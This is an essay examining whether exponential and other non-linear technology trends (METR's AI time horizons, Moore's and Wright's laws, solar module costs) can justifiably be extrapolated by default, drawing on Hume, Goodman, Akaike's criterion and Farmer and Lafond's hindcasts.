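# Is it justified to assume that non-linear technology trends will continue?

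## What it means to extrapolate a non-linear trend by default

Trend extrapolation means forecasting a quantity by continuing the curve fitted to its past values. Forecasters have applied it to the number of components on a computer chip, the price of solar panels and the abilities of artificial intelligence. These curves are non-linear because the quantities have tended to change by a percentage each year rather than by a fixed amount. The predicted changes quickly become very large, so it matters a good deal whether a forecaster may simply assume that the curve will continue.

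The dispute is most prominent in AI. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a paper on the decade ahead, and Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) listed "Trust the trendlines" first among its takeaways. Aschenbrenner extrapolated past improvements in AI models to 2027 and found it "strikingly plausible" that by then they could do the work of an AI researcher. Later that year Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, called the reasoning behind AI forecasts "crude trend extrapolation" and argued that nobody can predict whether progress in capabilities will slow down. If they are right, the 2027 date is speculation. But declining to extend the trend is also a forecast of sorts, and Aschenbrenner could point to years of sceptics who had done so and been wrong.

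### Four shapes of growth

Here $y$ is the quantity, $a$ is its starting value and $t$ is the time since the start. Linear growth adds the same amount $b$ in every period. Exponential growth multiplies the quantity by the same factor in every period, so it always doubles in the same time $T$, called the doubling time. A price that falls exponentially has a halving time instead. In superexponential growth, the percentage growth rate itself rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. The formula in the table is one simple version, in which a positive number $c$ sets how fast the rate rises. An S-curve starts out close to exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling $K$. The standard S-curve is the logistic curve.

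The numbers below take $a = b = T = 1$, $c = 1/20$ and a ceiling of 100.

| Shape | Formula | t = 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $y = a + bt$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Exponential | $y = a \cdot 2^{t/T}$ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Superexponential | $y = a \cdot 2^{t/T + ct^2}$ | 1 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 28 | 223 | 2,353 | 32,768 |
| S-shaped (logistic) | $y = K / (1 + (K/a - 1) \cdot 2^{-t/T})$ | 1 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 14 | 39 | 72 | 91 |

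After two periods the three non-linear curves are at 3.9, 4 and 4.6, close enough that measurement noise could easily make them hard to tell apart. After ten they are at 91, 1,024 and 32,768. The logistic curve stops steepening and begins to flatten at its inflection point, which is at half the ceiling and falls here between periods 6 and 7. By then its percentage growth rate has already dropped to about half its starting value.

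People may be bad at extrapolating non-linear trends. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) holds that people tend to expect linear change, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) attributes the repeated underestimation of AI progress to "exponential blindness". This criticism is fair when someone expects next year's gain to equal last year's, but it hardly applies to someone who expects an S-curve, because that person accepts the exponential growth so far and disputes only what comes after it.

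### Log scales and doubling times

On an ordinary axis, equal distances stand for equal differences. On a logarithmic axis they stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Taking the logarithm of the exponential formula gives

$$\log_2 y = \log_2 a + \frac{t}{T},$$

which is a straight line in $t$ with slope $1/T$. Superexponential growth bends upward on the same axis and an S-curve bends downward. This is why forecasters like log scales: exponential extrapolation comes down to laying a ruler along the points.

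The best-known AI chart, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, works this way. It plots each model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long human experts take. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) writes METR's trend as $\log h = \beta_0 + \beta_1 d$, where $h$ is the time horizon and $d$ is the model's release date. Exponentiating both sides gives $h = \exp(\beta_0 + \beta_1 d)$, an exponential with a doubling time of $\ln 2 / \beta_1$. A slope of about 0.099 per month gives METR's original doubling time of seven months.

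If a quantity grows exponentially with a doubling time of $T$ months, it grows by a factor of $2^{n/T}$ over $n$ months. With a doubling every seven months, it grows about 3.3 times in one year and 10.8 times in two. With a doubling every four months, it grows 8 times in one year and 64 times in two. Two forecasters can therefore agree that a trend is exponential and still differ about sixfold on where it will be in two years. Current AI forecasts face this problem because estimates of the doubling time have changed. METR's first report mentioned a possible speed-up in 2024, based on only six data points, and according to *METR Time Horizons*, the 2026 revision of the estimates confirmed it. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) puts the recent doubling time at three to four months.

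Whether a trend counts as non-linear also depends on the scale, so a claim that AI is improving exponentially needs to name the unit. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one capability score, and the best models' scores have risen linearly, by 0.55 units a year. Converted to time horizons, the same progress is exponential, with a doubling roughly every five months. The paper's three-year extrapolation is a gain of 1.65 units, which corresponds to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

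### What a series can measure

Arguments about technology trends draw on four kinds of series, and evidence about one kind does not automatically carry over to another.

Inputs are what people put into a technology: money, labour and, in AI, training compute, the total computation used to develop a model. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists compute among the series that METR and the research organisation Epoch AI track and extrapolate, along with capabilities, benchmark results and algorithmic efficiency (the capability gained per unit of compute). The definition of an input sets no upper limit, but budgets and power supplies do.

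Cost and performance series record what a technology delivers, such as the price of a watt of solar capacity or the number of components on a chip. These series have no built-in stopping point. A price cannot go below zero, but it can keep halving without getting there. Physics or economics may still stop the trend. In his 2026 essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives the example of the airspeed record, which several generations of engines pushed up to about 3,500 km/h. The record stayed there because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

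Adoption series count users, sales or installations, and these have a ceiling because a technology eventually runs out of people or uses to spread to. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) describes the S-curve as the path new technologies tend to follow to market saturation, and names two standard techniques for fitting it, Gompertz and Fisher-Pry substitution analysis. Different kinds of series are easy to confuse. In solar power, for example, the price of panels is a cost series and the number of panels installed is an adoption series, and one can flatten while the other continues its trend.

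Capability scores measure how well a system performs on tests, and only some of them have a ceiling. A percentage score cannot exceed 100, so it may flatten merely because the test has become too easy. Ge and colleagues explain that METR designed the time horizon partly because bounded scores cannot show whether growth is exponential, whereas a time horizon can rise without limit. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which statistically combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score, also has no fixed maximum.

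The four kinds also move at different speeds. Narayanan and colleagues recall that the technology behind the web had mostly settled by the mid-1990s, while web applications took another one or two decades to realise its potential. A forecaster who infers an economic effect directly from an extended capability curve ignores that lag. The 2026 review of AGI forecasting suggests that independent trend lines can corroborate one another. That is true, but growth in compute is one of the causes of growth in capability, so finding both on a straight line is weaker support than two unrelated series would give.

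### What "default" and "near-term" can mean

Some people use a default as a starting estimate, then adjust it using information about the particular case. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a forecast made this way in January 2026. The leading model then had a time horizon of about five hours. The trend since 2019, slightly under two doublings a year, implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because recent growth might have been faster than the long-run trend, Cotra raised the median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of around 15 and an 80th of around 40. Within weeks METR estimated a new model's time horizon at about 12 hours (with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66), and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative.

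Others use "default" to mean a rule about who has to give reasons. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander argues that anyone who claims AI capabilities will never reach some alarming level must explain why. They should either offer a model of what drives progress and show where existing models go wrong, or explain why someone without a model should expect anything other than continuation. This seems a reasonable reply to someone who says only that all exponentials end, but it is shakier as a general rule. Ge and colleagues point out that data alone cannot rule out either continued exponential growth or a plateau. If that is right, it is not obvious why only one side should owe an explanation. Some further reason is needed, such as a record showing that curves of this kind usually continue.

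Sometimes the extrapolation is used as the forecast without adjustment. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* extends the seven-month doubling and forecasts AI roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is more cautious about its projection. It calls the method "naive" and notes that the method leaves out whatever drives the trend, which might slow progress or, if AI systems speed up AI research, accelerate it.

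An extrapolated trend can serve as a final forecast or as a starting estimate, and these uses need very different amounts of support. A final forecast has to account for everything relevant already, while a starting estimate only has to be better than other starting points, such as assuming no change or a growth rate that gradually fades. The claim worth testing is the modest one, that continuing the curve is the right default, meaning the forecast one starts from before weighing information specific to the case and departs from only for a reason. This claim can hold even if an exponential will probably bend at some point, and it is not enough on its own to predict when human-level AI will arrive.

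The claim also covers only the near term. A forecast is near-term when the period it covers is short relative to the length of the record behind it. METR's series starts in 2019, so a two-year forecast made at the end of 2026 covers about a quarter as many years as the data. METR's original extrapolation extended up to five years ahead on six years of data, which is not near-term. A two-year forecast based on the faster pace since 2024 isn't really near-term either, because it leaves out most of the record.

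### From Moore's law to a four-part argument

Technology forecasting predates AI. Lafond's *Forecasting Technological Progress* cites work going back to S. C. Gilfillan's 1937 "The Prediction of Inventions". The National Research Council dates the modern discipline to *Toward New Horizons*, a 1945 report to the US Army Air Forces from a committee under Theodore von Karman, which relied on expert opinion. The RAND Corporation, which the US government set up in the late 1940s partly to forecast technology for the Air Force, then developed the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. Private companies took up forecasting in the 1960s and 1970s, and better computers later encouraged the use of data-based methods.

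The most famous extrapolation dates from 1965, when Gordon Moore, later a cofounder of Intel, saw that the density of components on a chip was doubling roughly every year and predicted that it would continue to do so. Growth stayed exponential but not at that rate, and people now usually state Moore's law as a doubling every two years. Over a decade, doubling every year multiplies density by 1,024, while doubling every two years multiplies it by 32. The Star is therefore generous in crediting the observation with holding up for more than 50 years, and even this standard success story is weaker support for extrapolation than its reputation suggests.

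For continuation to be the right default forecast in the near term, four things have to be true.

1. Past data show which curve is at work. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, disputes this for AI: several curves fit METR's results about equally well and then disagree strongly about the future. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* makes the plainer complaint that the line does not have many points on it.
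2. Curves of this kind have tended to persist. Aschenbrenner's appeal to trendlines that "were right" rests on a single technology, and one long run of success could be luck. The premise needs a count across many technologies, including the ones that stalled.
3. Nobody knows of anything that is about to bend this particular curve. The National Research Council warns that extrapolation becomes less reliable when the forces behind a trend change substantially. Narayanan and colleagues thought they could name such a change in 2024: developers had already trained their models on most of the readily available data.
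4. The plotted quantity stands for the thing the forecaster wants to predict. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, call it "misguided" to predict future AI from METR's chart, because the time horizon depends on which tasks the testers happen to choose and covers only software. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds figures from inside the companies: at an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks come out 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

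## Why past data alone do not show which curve is at work

The sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 looks like repeated doubling, which would make the next term 32 and the tenth 512. But the same five numbers also come from counting the regions inside a circle when straight lines join every pair of points on its edge and no three lines cross at the same spot inside the circle. One point leaves the circle whole, while two, three, four and five points give 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. Six points give 31 regions, and ten give 256.

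The number of regions for $n$ points is

$$R(n) = 1 + \binom{n}{2} + \binom{n}{4},$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ points out of $n$. The 1 is the uncut circle. Every line adds a region, and there is one line for each pair of points. Every crossing adds another region, and each set of four points produces exactly one crossing. Five points therefore give 1 + 10 + 5 = 16 regions, and six give 1 + 15 + 15 = 31. In 1949 the mathematician Leo Moser used this sequence to warn against generalising from a few observations.

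A sixth observation would have ruled out doubling, but it would not have left only one rule standing. The formula

$$2^{n-1} - \frac{(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4)(n-5)}{120}$$

also gives 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 31, and then 58 where the circle gives 57. By adding terms of this kind, anyone can write a rule that fits a finite record exactly and then continues however they like. Mathematicians know that the seventh number is 57 because they know how the lines divide the circle. Looking harder at the first six would not have told them.

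### In what respect a trend continues

David Hume raised the general problem in 1739. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* explains that he considered two kinds of argument for conclusions that go beyond experience, "demonstrative" and "probable". A demonstrative argument relies on logic alone, which cannot establish that solar panels will keep getting cheaper, because their price could stop falling tomorrow without contradiction. A probable argument relies on experience, for instance that prices which have fallen for decades usually keep falling. But that experience matters only if the past is a guide to the future, which is the point in dispute. Hume accepted that people do reason this way and asked what justifies it.

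Hume's problem of induction does not help in choosing between curves, because anyone who makes a forecast has already set it aside. Someone who expects solar prices to level off because earlier technologies levelled off is also reasoning from past to future, and so is someone who expects no change.

Nelson Goodman's argument in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) is more troublesome for forecasters, because it applies even if the past is a guide to the future. If every emerald examined so far is green, that seems to support the claim that all emeralds are green. Goodman then defined a new word, "grue", using some future date. An object is grue if it is examined before that date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Since the date has not arrived, the green emeralds examined so far are all grue as well, and the claim that all emeralds are grue has exactly as many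 confirming cases as the claim that all emeralds are green. But the first claim implies that emeralds first examined after the date will be blue, and the second implies that they will be green.

The objection that "grue" is a trick, because its definition mentions a date and that of "green" does not, depends on the language one starts with. Goodman answered it by adding "bleen", which applies to blue objects examined before the date and to green objects otherwise. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would need a date to define "green", as grue if examined before the date and bleen if not. "It will go on as before" is true both of emeralds that stay green and of emeralds that stay grue, so it is empty until someone says in which respect things will go on as before.

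The technological counterpart of "grue" is a curve that is exponential until the end of 2026 and flat afterwards. It fits a record ending in 2026 as well as a plain exponential does, but hardly anyone would take it seriously. Growth is a harder case than emeralds because some of the rival patterns are ordinary. If an index rises from 100 to 110 in a year, it could be growing by 10 points a year or by 10% a year. The next reading would be 120 in the first case and 121 in the second. Ten years after the start, the index would be at 200 or 259, and after thirty years at 400 or 1,745.

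Ten years of reasonably accurate readings would settle the choice between these two rules. Such data can rule out many curves, but not all of them. An S-curve that starts at the same rate as the exponential and has a ceiling of 10,000 would still be within 2% of it after ten years.

### Straight on which scale?

Forecasters who defend an exponential often point out how straight it looks on a log scale. The trouble is that a suitable scale can straighten any steadily rising curve. If $y = f(t)$, one can plot $f^{-1}(y)$ instead of $y$, and the result is a straight line by construction. The logarithm does this for exponentials. For the logistic curve with starting value $a$, ceiling $K$ and initial doubling time $T$, the job falls to the log-odds:

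$$\log_2 \frac{y}{K-y} = \frac{t}{T} - \log_2\left(\frac{K}{a} - 1\right).$$

Fisher-Pry substitution analysis uses this scale. A ruler laid along the points there gives a plateau.

A quantity has gone from 16 to 32, and the table shows what a forecaster would predict by extending the straight line between those readings on each of four different scales.

| Vertical axis | What stays constant along a straight line | Next three readings |
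|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The increase per period | 48, 64, 80 |
| Logarithmic | The percentage increase in $y$ | 64, 128, 256 |
| Log-odds, ceiling of 100 | The percentage increase in $y/(100-y)$ | 54, 74, 88 |
| Reciprocal, $1/y$ | The fall in $1/y$ | Infinite at once |

Two readings are a very short record, and any two points lie on a straight line. A long and accurate series would bend visibly on most of these axes, but its straightness on the remaining one would show only that some quantity had stayed constant so far. On a log scale, that quantity is the percentage growth rate. Forty years of steady percentage growth is a real fact about a technology, and a more impressive one if the forecaster chose the log scale before seeing the data. It still doesn't explain why the percentage growth rate, rather than some other quantity, should stay constant for the next five years.

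Changing units is harmless in itself. For example, the capability scores and time horizons in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* lead to the same forecast. But it is a mistake to treat the straightness of the trend line as an additional reason to believe that forecast.

There are sometimes good statistical reasons to prefer one scale. Measurement errors in prices, for instance, tend to be a percentage of the price, so the points scatter more evenly around the line on a log scale and the fit is more reliable. But this argument concerns only the noise around the trend, which can stay the same while the trend itself bends.

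### Curves with a track record

Goodman still thought that some predictions are better than others. He thought that people should prefer "entrenched" predicates, meaning those often used in earlier predictions. By this standard, "green" is better than "grue", which has no history of such use.

Bonk (2023) extends the idea to curves, arguing in *Functionspaces, simplicity and curve fitting* that when scientists call a function simple, they are mostly registering how often functions of that type have succeeded. An electrical engineer who sees an oscillation, for example, tries a sine wave first because sine waves have worked extremely well for electromagnetic processes. On this view, nothing about the formula itself makes it simple, and some other function would look simple to us if nature and scientific practice had gone differently.

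This is a decent reason to ignore the curve that stops abruptly at the end of 2026, since nobody has had success with such curves. It helps less in choosing between an exponential and an S-curve. Exponentials have worked in many fields, but biologists and market researchers have also long used S-curves successfully. Entrenched curves can also turn out to be wrong. Bonk suggests that astronomers kept to circles less because of ideals of perfection than because circles had described planetary orbits well. Kepler replaced them with ellipses in 1609.

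If entrenchment is a matter of past success, someone has to decide which successes count. Bonk leaves open whether to count within one subject or across all of science, though he thinks experts can estimate which of two functions has done better without an exact tally. For technology trends, a hindcast can improve on expert impressions. It forecasts from data up to a past date and scores the result against what followed. This can measure how often continuing an exponential has worked across many technologies, which would provide support from outside the series in question.

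### Simplicity and Akaike's criterion

Another reply is that the exponential is the simpler curve. There is a sound statistical reason to care about simplicity. Every measurement contains some error, and a formula with more adjustable parameters can always get closer to the data points, but it does so partly by fitting the error, which statisticians call overfitting.

Suppose a quantity's true values in five successive periods are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and measurements alternate between about 7% too high and 7% too low. The readings are then 1.07, 1.87, 4.29, 7.46 and 17.1. A straight line fitted to their logarithms has two parameters, misses every point slightly and predicts 32.4 for the sixth period, when the true value is 32. A fourth-degree polynomial fitted to the same logarithms has five parameters and passes through every point exactly, but it predicts 274 for the sixth period.

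The statistician Hirotugu Akaike worked out in the early 1970s how much a good fit should be discounted for this. Let $k$ be the number of adjustable parameters, and let $\hat{L}$ be the probability (or probability density) of the observed data under the best-fitting version of the model. Akaike's information criterion is

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln \hat{L},$$

and the model with the lowest value wins. The reasoning is that a model always fits the data used to tune it better than it would fit fresh data from the same source. Akaike showed that the gap in $\ln \hat{L}$ averages about one unit per parameter, provided that the sample is large and the model is not too far from the truth. Subtracting $k$ therefore gives a fair estimate of how the model would do on fresh data. (Multiplying by −2 is only a convention.) With 20 observations and normally distributed errors, an extra parameter has to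 cut the sum of squared errors by about 10% to pay for itself.

Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober brought this result to philosophers' attention in 1994. They argued that it finally explains why simplicity matters, because simpler models, other things being equal, can be expected to predict more accurately. *Simplicity in Model Selection*, a chapter on this literature, calls their paper "quite a revelation", because philosophers had treated simplicity as an obscure metaphysical notion and the paper offered a mechanical rule. Bonk is less convinced, because the criterion rewards having few parameters and he sees no good argument that this is what simplicity is. For example, two standard models of how salmon grow have the same number of parameters but don't look equally simple. The count can also depend on how the formula is written, since a product $a \cdot b$ might be one parameter or two.

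For trends, the dispute about the word "simplicity" matters less than the phrase "fresh data from the same source". Akaike's result concerns data that the same process generates over the same range. In a time series, this would mean measuring the same years again, but a forecaster wants to know about different years. The logistic curve from the earlier comparison, with its ceiling of 100, is almost the same as the exponential for the first two periods. If measurements are at all noisy, Akaike's criterion will usually favour the exponential because it has one parameter fewer. That is a sensible choice for describing those two periods, but it is almost no evidence about the ceiling, because the criterion would have favoured the exponential at that stage whether or not there was one.

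Statisticians have since adapted the criterion for predictions outside the observed range, where the ordinary version tends to select models that are too complex. This is one reason to prefer simple curves, including the exponential. But the adapted versions correct for errors in estimating a model's parameters, and no such correction can reveal a ceiling that has not yet affected the data.

Counting parameters also doesn't determine which simple curve to use. A straight line on an ordinary scale and an exponential each have two parameters, so they receive the same penalty and only the fit can separate them. Sometimes the simple curve is wrong. The formula for the number of regions in a circle is a fourth-degree polynomial. Someone who fits polynomials without knowing any geometry would have to estimate five coefficients, one for every observation in 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, so a rule that penalises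 parameters would wrongly select doubling.

### Processes that compound

Money in a savings account grows exponentially because each year's interest is a fixed fraction of the balance. In symbols, $dy/dt = ry$, which has the solution $y = ae^{rt}$. This reason for expecting exponential growth doesn't depend on the shape of the graph. If a technology improves in the same way, say because better machines help engineers build still better ones, then its percentage growth rate stays constant. That would answer Goodman's question about the respect in which the future will resemble the past, and it would justify using a log scale.

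But the feedback has to be exactly proportional, and "improvement feeds on itself" is a much looser claim. A more general version is

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = ry^{p},$$

where $p = 1$ gives the exponential. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles in the first period. With $p = 1$ it reaches 1,024 after ten periods. With $p = 0.75$ it reaches only 70, because growth then follows a fourth power of time, much like the regions in the circle. With $p = 1.1$ it reaches about 65,000 and becomes infinite before period fifteen. All three describe a process in which improvement speeds up further improvement. Few people who appeal to compounding in technology have measured $p$, and small differences in it matter enormously.

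S-curves compound as well. The logistic curve satisfies $dy/dt = ry(1 - y/K)$, which is the savings-account equation multiplied by the fraction of the ceiling $K$ that remains. While $y$ is small, that fraction is close to 1, so growth is nearly exponential. Compounding is therefore a reason to expect exponential growth only while nothing is running short. Growth can also be exponential without any feedback. If companies spend 50% more on computing every year and prices stay constant, the amount of computing they buy will grow exponentially until their budgets stop growing.

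Understanding the process behind a trend is still more useful than finding a curve that fits the data well, because it gives the forecaster other things to check. For example, the forecaster can check whether the fraction reinvested has changed or how much room is left below the ceiling.

### How much a near-term forecast needs

Past data do not, in general, show which curve is at work. A long, clean record rules out a great many curves, but those that still fit will include some with very different futures. A near-term forecast can still be justified if the plausible curves that fit the data stay close together over the forecast period.

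Different curves often look alike for a while. Bonk notes that under mild conditions any relationship between two quantities is roughly linear over a small enough interval, including on a log scale. An exponential growing by 93% per period stays within about 4% of the earlier logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 for its first four periods, so modest measurement error would hide the difference. Continuing that exponential gives a forecast that is 10% too high one period later, 32% too high after two periods and 2.7 times the logistic value after four.

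If the ceiling were 10,000, an exponential fitted in the same way would be only about 2% too high after four periods. So the same method, used at the same point and over the same forecast distance, can be very accurate or badly wrong, depending on a ceiling that barely affects the early readings. To judge which is more likely, a forecaster has to look at how similar series later behaved or at what is producing the growth.

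## How well exponential extrapolation has predicted technology costs

Cost data are the best place to check how well extrapolation has worked. Researchers have collected long cost series for dozens of technologies and tested whether continuing the curve would have predicted later costs. J. Doyne Farmer, a complexity scientist at Oxford and the Santa Fe Institute, co-wrote all four of the main studies, and they share much of their data. They amount to one large test refined by several teams, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem.

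### Falling with time or with experience

In this literature "Moore's law" means something broader than a doubling of the components on a chip. It is the hypothesis that a technology's unit cost falls by a constant percentage per year:

$$p_t = p_0 e^{\mu t},$$

where $p_t$ is the inflation-adjusted cost in year $t$, $p_0$ is the starting cost and $\mu$ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper.

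Wright's law, which goes back to Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aeroplane manufacture, puts experience in the place of time. Cost falls by a constant percentage whenever cumulative production (the total number of units ever made) doubles:

$$p = Bx^{\omega},$$

where $x$ is cumulative production, $B$ is a constant and $\omega$ is a negative exponent. For solar modules, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated $\omega$ at −0.38. Each doubling therefore multiplies the cost by $2^{-0.38}$, or 0.77, which is a fall of 23%.

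The laws have different implications for policy. If experience causes costs to fall, a government can make solar panels cheaper by buying more of them, whereas under Moore's law costs fall over time regardless of how many it buys. But the laws give the same forecast whenever cumulative production grows exponentially, as Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. If cumulative production $x$ grows at a rate $r$, Wright's law makes cost change at the rate $\omega r$, which is Moore's law with $\mu = \omega r$. For solar modules, $\omega$ is −0.38 and $r$ has been about 0.318 a year, so $\mu$ is −0.121. Lafond and colleagues got the same figure from the prices alone.

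Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six proposed laws on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They tested each law by forecasting later costs from every possible starting year in the data. Wright's law was the most accurate, and Moore's law came close behind but did somewhat worse further into the future. A formula that combined time and experience fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that they dropped it, a sign of overfitting. Differences between technologies affected forecast accuracy about ten times as much as differences between laws.

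Sahal's point explains the near-tie, since cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. When Lafond and colleagues ran a similar test on 51 technologies, Wright's law beat Moore's law only slightly, even though they gave it the actual future production figures, which no real forecaster has. Cumulative production includes the output of every past year, so one boom or slump barely changes it, and it rises almost as steadily as time. If production grows by about 10% a year, their formula implies that growth in cumulative production has only about 5% of the variance of growth in annual production.

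A forecaster who extends a cost curve through time may therefore be assuming, without noticing, that production will keep growing at its old rate. If the growth rate of cumulative solar production halved, the yearly fall in module prices would shrink from about 11% to 6% under Wright's law but stay at about 11% under Moore's law. Nagy and colleagues had too few examples of such slowdowns to tell which law is right.

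### Why shocks accumulate

A ranking of methods does not show how far wrong the best of them is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tackled that problem for Moore's law. Let $y_t$ be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost in year $t$. They assume that

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t,$$

where $n_t$ is a random shock with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $K$. This is a random walk with drift: each year the log of the cost moves by the usual amount $\mu$, plus or minus some luck, from wherever it was the year before.

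The alternative is to draw a trend line through all the data and treat departures from it as temporary. Suppose a product costs $100 and normally gets 10% cheaper each year, but in the third year a shortage makes it 20% more expensive than it would have been. It then costs $87 instead of $73. A trend-line forecast for the fourth year is $66, as if the shortage had never happened, while a random-walk forecast takes 10% off the latest price and gives $79. Nagy and colleagues used trend lines, and because solar prices had recently risen, their solar forecast began with a sudden drop. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially for forecasts of the near future.

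To forecast $\tau$ years ahead, they take the latest value and add $\tau$ times the average yearly change over the past $m$ years, written $\hat{\mu}$. The forecast error is then

$$\mathcal{E} = \tau(\mu - \hat{\mu}) + \sum_{i=t+1}^{t+\tau} n_i.$$

The sum is the accumulated noise. Each year's shock has a variance of $K^2$, and the variances of independent shocks add up, so $\tau$ years contribute $\tau K^2$. The other term comes from misjudging the rate. An average of $m$ yearly changes has a variance of $K^2/m$, and multiplying the error by $\tau$ multiplies its variance by $\tau^2$. Together these give an expected squared error of

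$$E[\mathcal{E}^2] = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

The table shows this quantity in units of $K^2$.

| Years ahead ($\tau$) | Accumulated noise | Error in the rate, $m = 5$ | Total, $m = 5$ | Total, $m = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 6.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 15 |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 40 |

Accumulated noise and error in the estimated growth rate contribute equally to forecast error when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back. Beyond that point, error in the growth rate contributes more. This is a good reason to call a forecast near-term only if it covers a short period compared with the record. A longer record reduces the error in the rate but not the error from future shocks.

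### The hindcast

Farmer and Lafond started with cost series for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each technology, they averaged five consecutive yearly changes, projected that average forward, and compared the result with the actual cost in every later year on record, up to 20 years ahead. They then moved forward a year and repeated the exercise, producing 6,391 forecasts in all. They chose the very short five-year window to get as many tests as possible.

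The errors grew with forecast distance as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it implies. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to shocks that are not independent, since an unusually good year tends to follow another good one. They extended the model so that the shock in year $t$ is $n_t = v_t + \theta v_{t-1}$, where the $v_t$ are independent and $\theta$ sets how much of the previous year's $v$ carries over. Setting $\theta$ to 0.63 matched the errors well at nearly every distance.

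That match is less impressive because they chose $\theta = 0.63$ to produce it. When they estimated $\theta$ from the individual series instead, the average was about 0.25, which gives error bands that are too narrow. So the overall width of the bands was partly fitted to the hindcast rather than predicted. Still, adjusting one number could easily have failed to produce a match at all twenty distances.

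The results for longer windows are better evidence that trends persist. When Farmer and Lafond lengthened the window from 4 years to 16, the errors shrank by roughly as much as they would if each technology had a constant underlying rate. If the rates had drifted a lot, old data would have been misleading and short windows would have done better. Some of the series contain trend breaks, and the errors include their effects, but the breaks were not large or common enough to make old data useless.

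Forecasts up to 11 years ahead had no significant bias. Over longer periods, costs fell somewhat more slowly than forecast. A damped trend, in which the growth rate gradually fades, might reduce this error, but few of the series are long enough to provide much evidence about forecasts that far ahead.

Technologies that improve faster are also more erratic, and Farmer and Lafond's fitted line puts $K$ at about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the rate of improvement. Their formula then implies the following accuracy for a five-year forecast based on 15 yearly changes.

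| Rate of improvement | Median forecast for cost | Approximate 95% band around the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 a year (a fall of about 10%) | Down 39% | A factor of 1.9 either way |
| 0.50 a year (a fall of about 39%) | Down 92% | A factor of 14 either way |

In both cases, the chance that the cost does not fall is only around 3% to 6%. The hindcast therefore gives good grounds for expecting a falling cost to keep falling over five years, but much weaker grounds for predicting what the cost will be.

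### Solar modules in 2025

Farmer and Lafond also made a real forecast, for solar modules, and enough time has passed to check it. The price in 2013 was $0.82 per watt of capacity. They had 33 yearly changes, with $\mu = -0.10$ and $K = 0.15$. For 2025, 12 years ahead, the median forecast in 2013 dollars is

$$0.82 \times e^{-0.10 \times 12} \approx 0.25.$$

For the error band, $\tau + \tau^2/m$ is $12 + 144/33$, or about 16.4. If shocks were independent, the variance of the log price would be 0.15² × 16.4, or 0.37. Setting $\theta$ to 0.63 raises the variance to 0.67, for a standard deviation of 0.82. Dividing and multiplying $0.25 by $e^{0.82}$, or about 2.27, gives a 68% band from $0.11 to $0.56. The 95% band runs from $0.05 to about $1.23.

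Modules actually cost about $0.09 per watt at the end of 2025, according to figures from the industry's ITRPV report quoted by Human Progress. The general US price level rose by a little over a third between 2013 and 2025, so this is about $0.07 in 2013 dollars. The median forecast was nearly four times the actual price. Prices had fallen by about 19% a year, twice as fast as the trend. The result is inside the 95% band but outside the 68% band, and a price that low had only about a 5% chance under the method.

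The size of the forecast error depends on which modules are counted. In *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026) give average 2025 prices in Europe of $0.15 for high-efficiency modules and $0.27 for bifacial modules, which collect light on both sides and make up most of the market. In 2013 dollars, these prices are about $0.11 and $0.20. Such differences can be hard to see in long price charts. For example, the chart in Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) joins three sources and switches to European benchmark prices in 2010.

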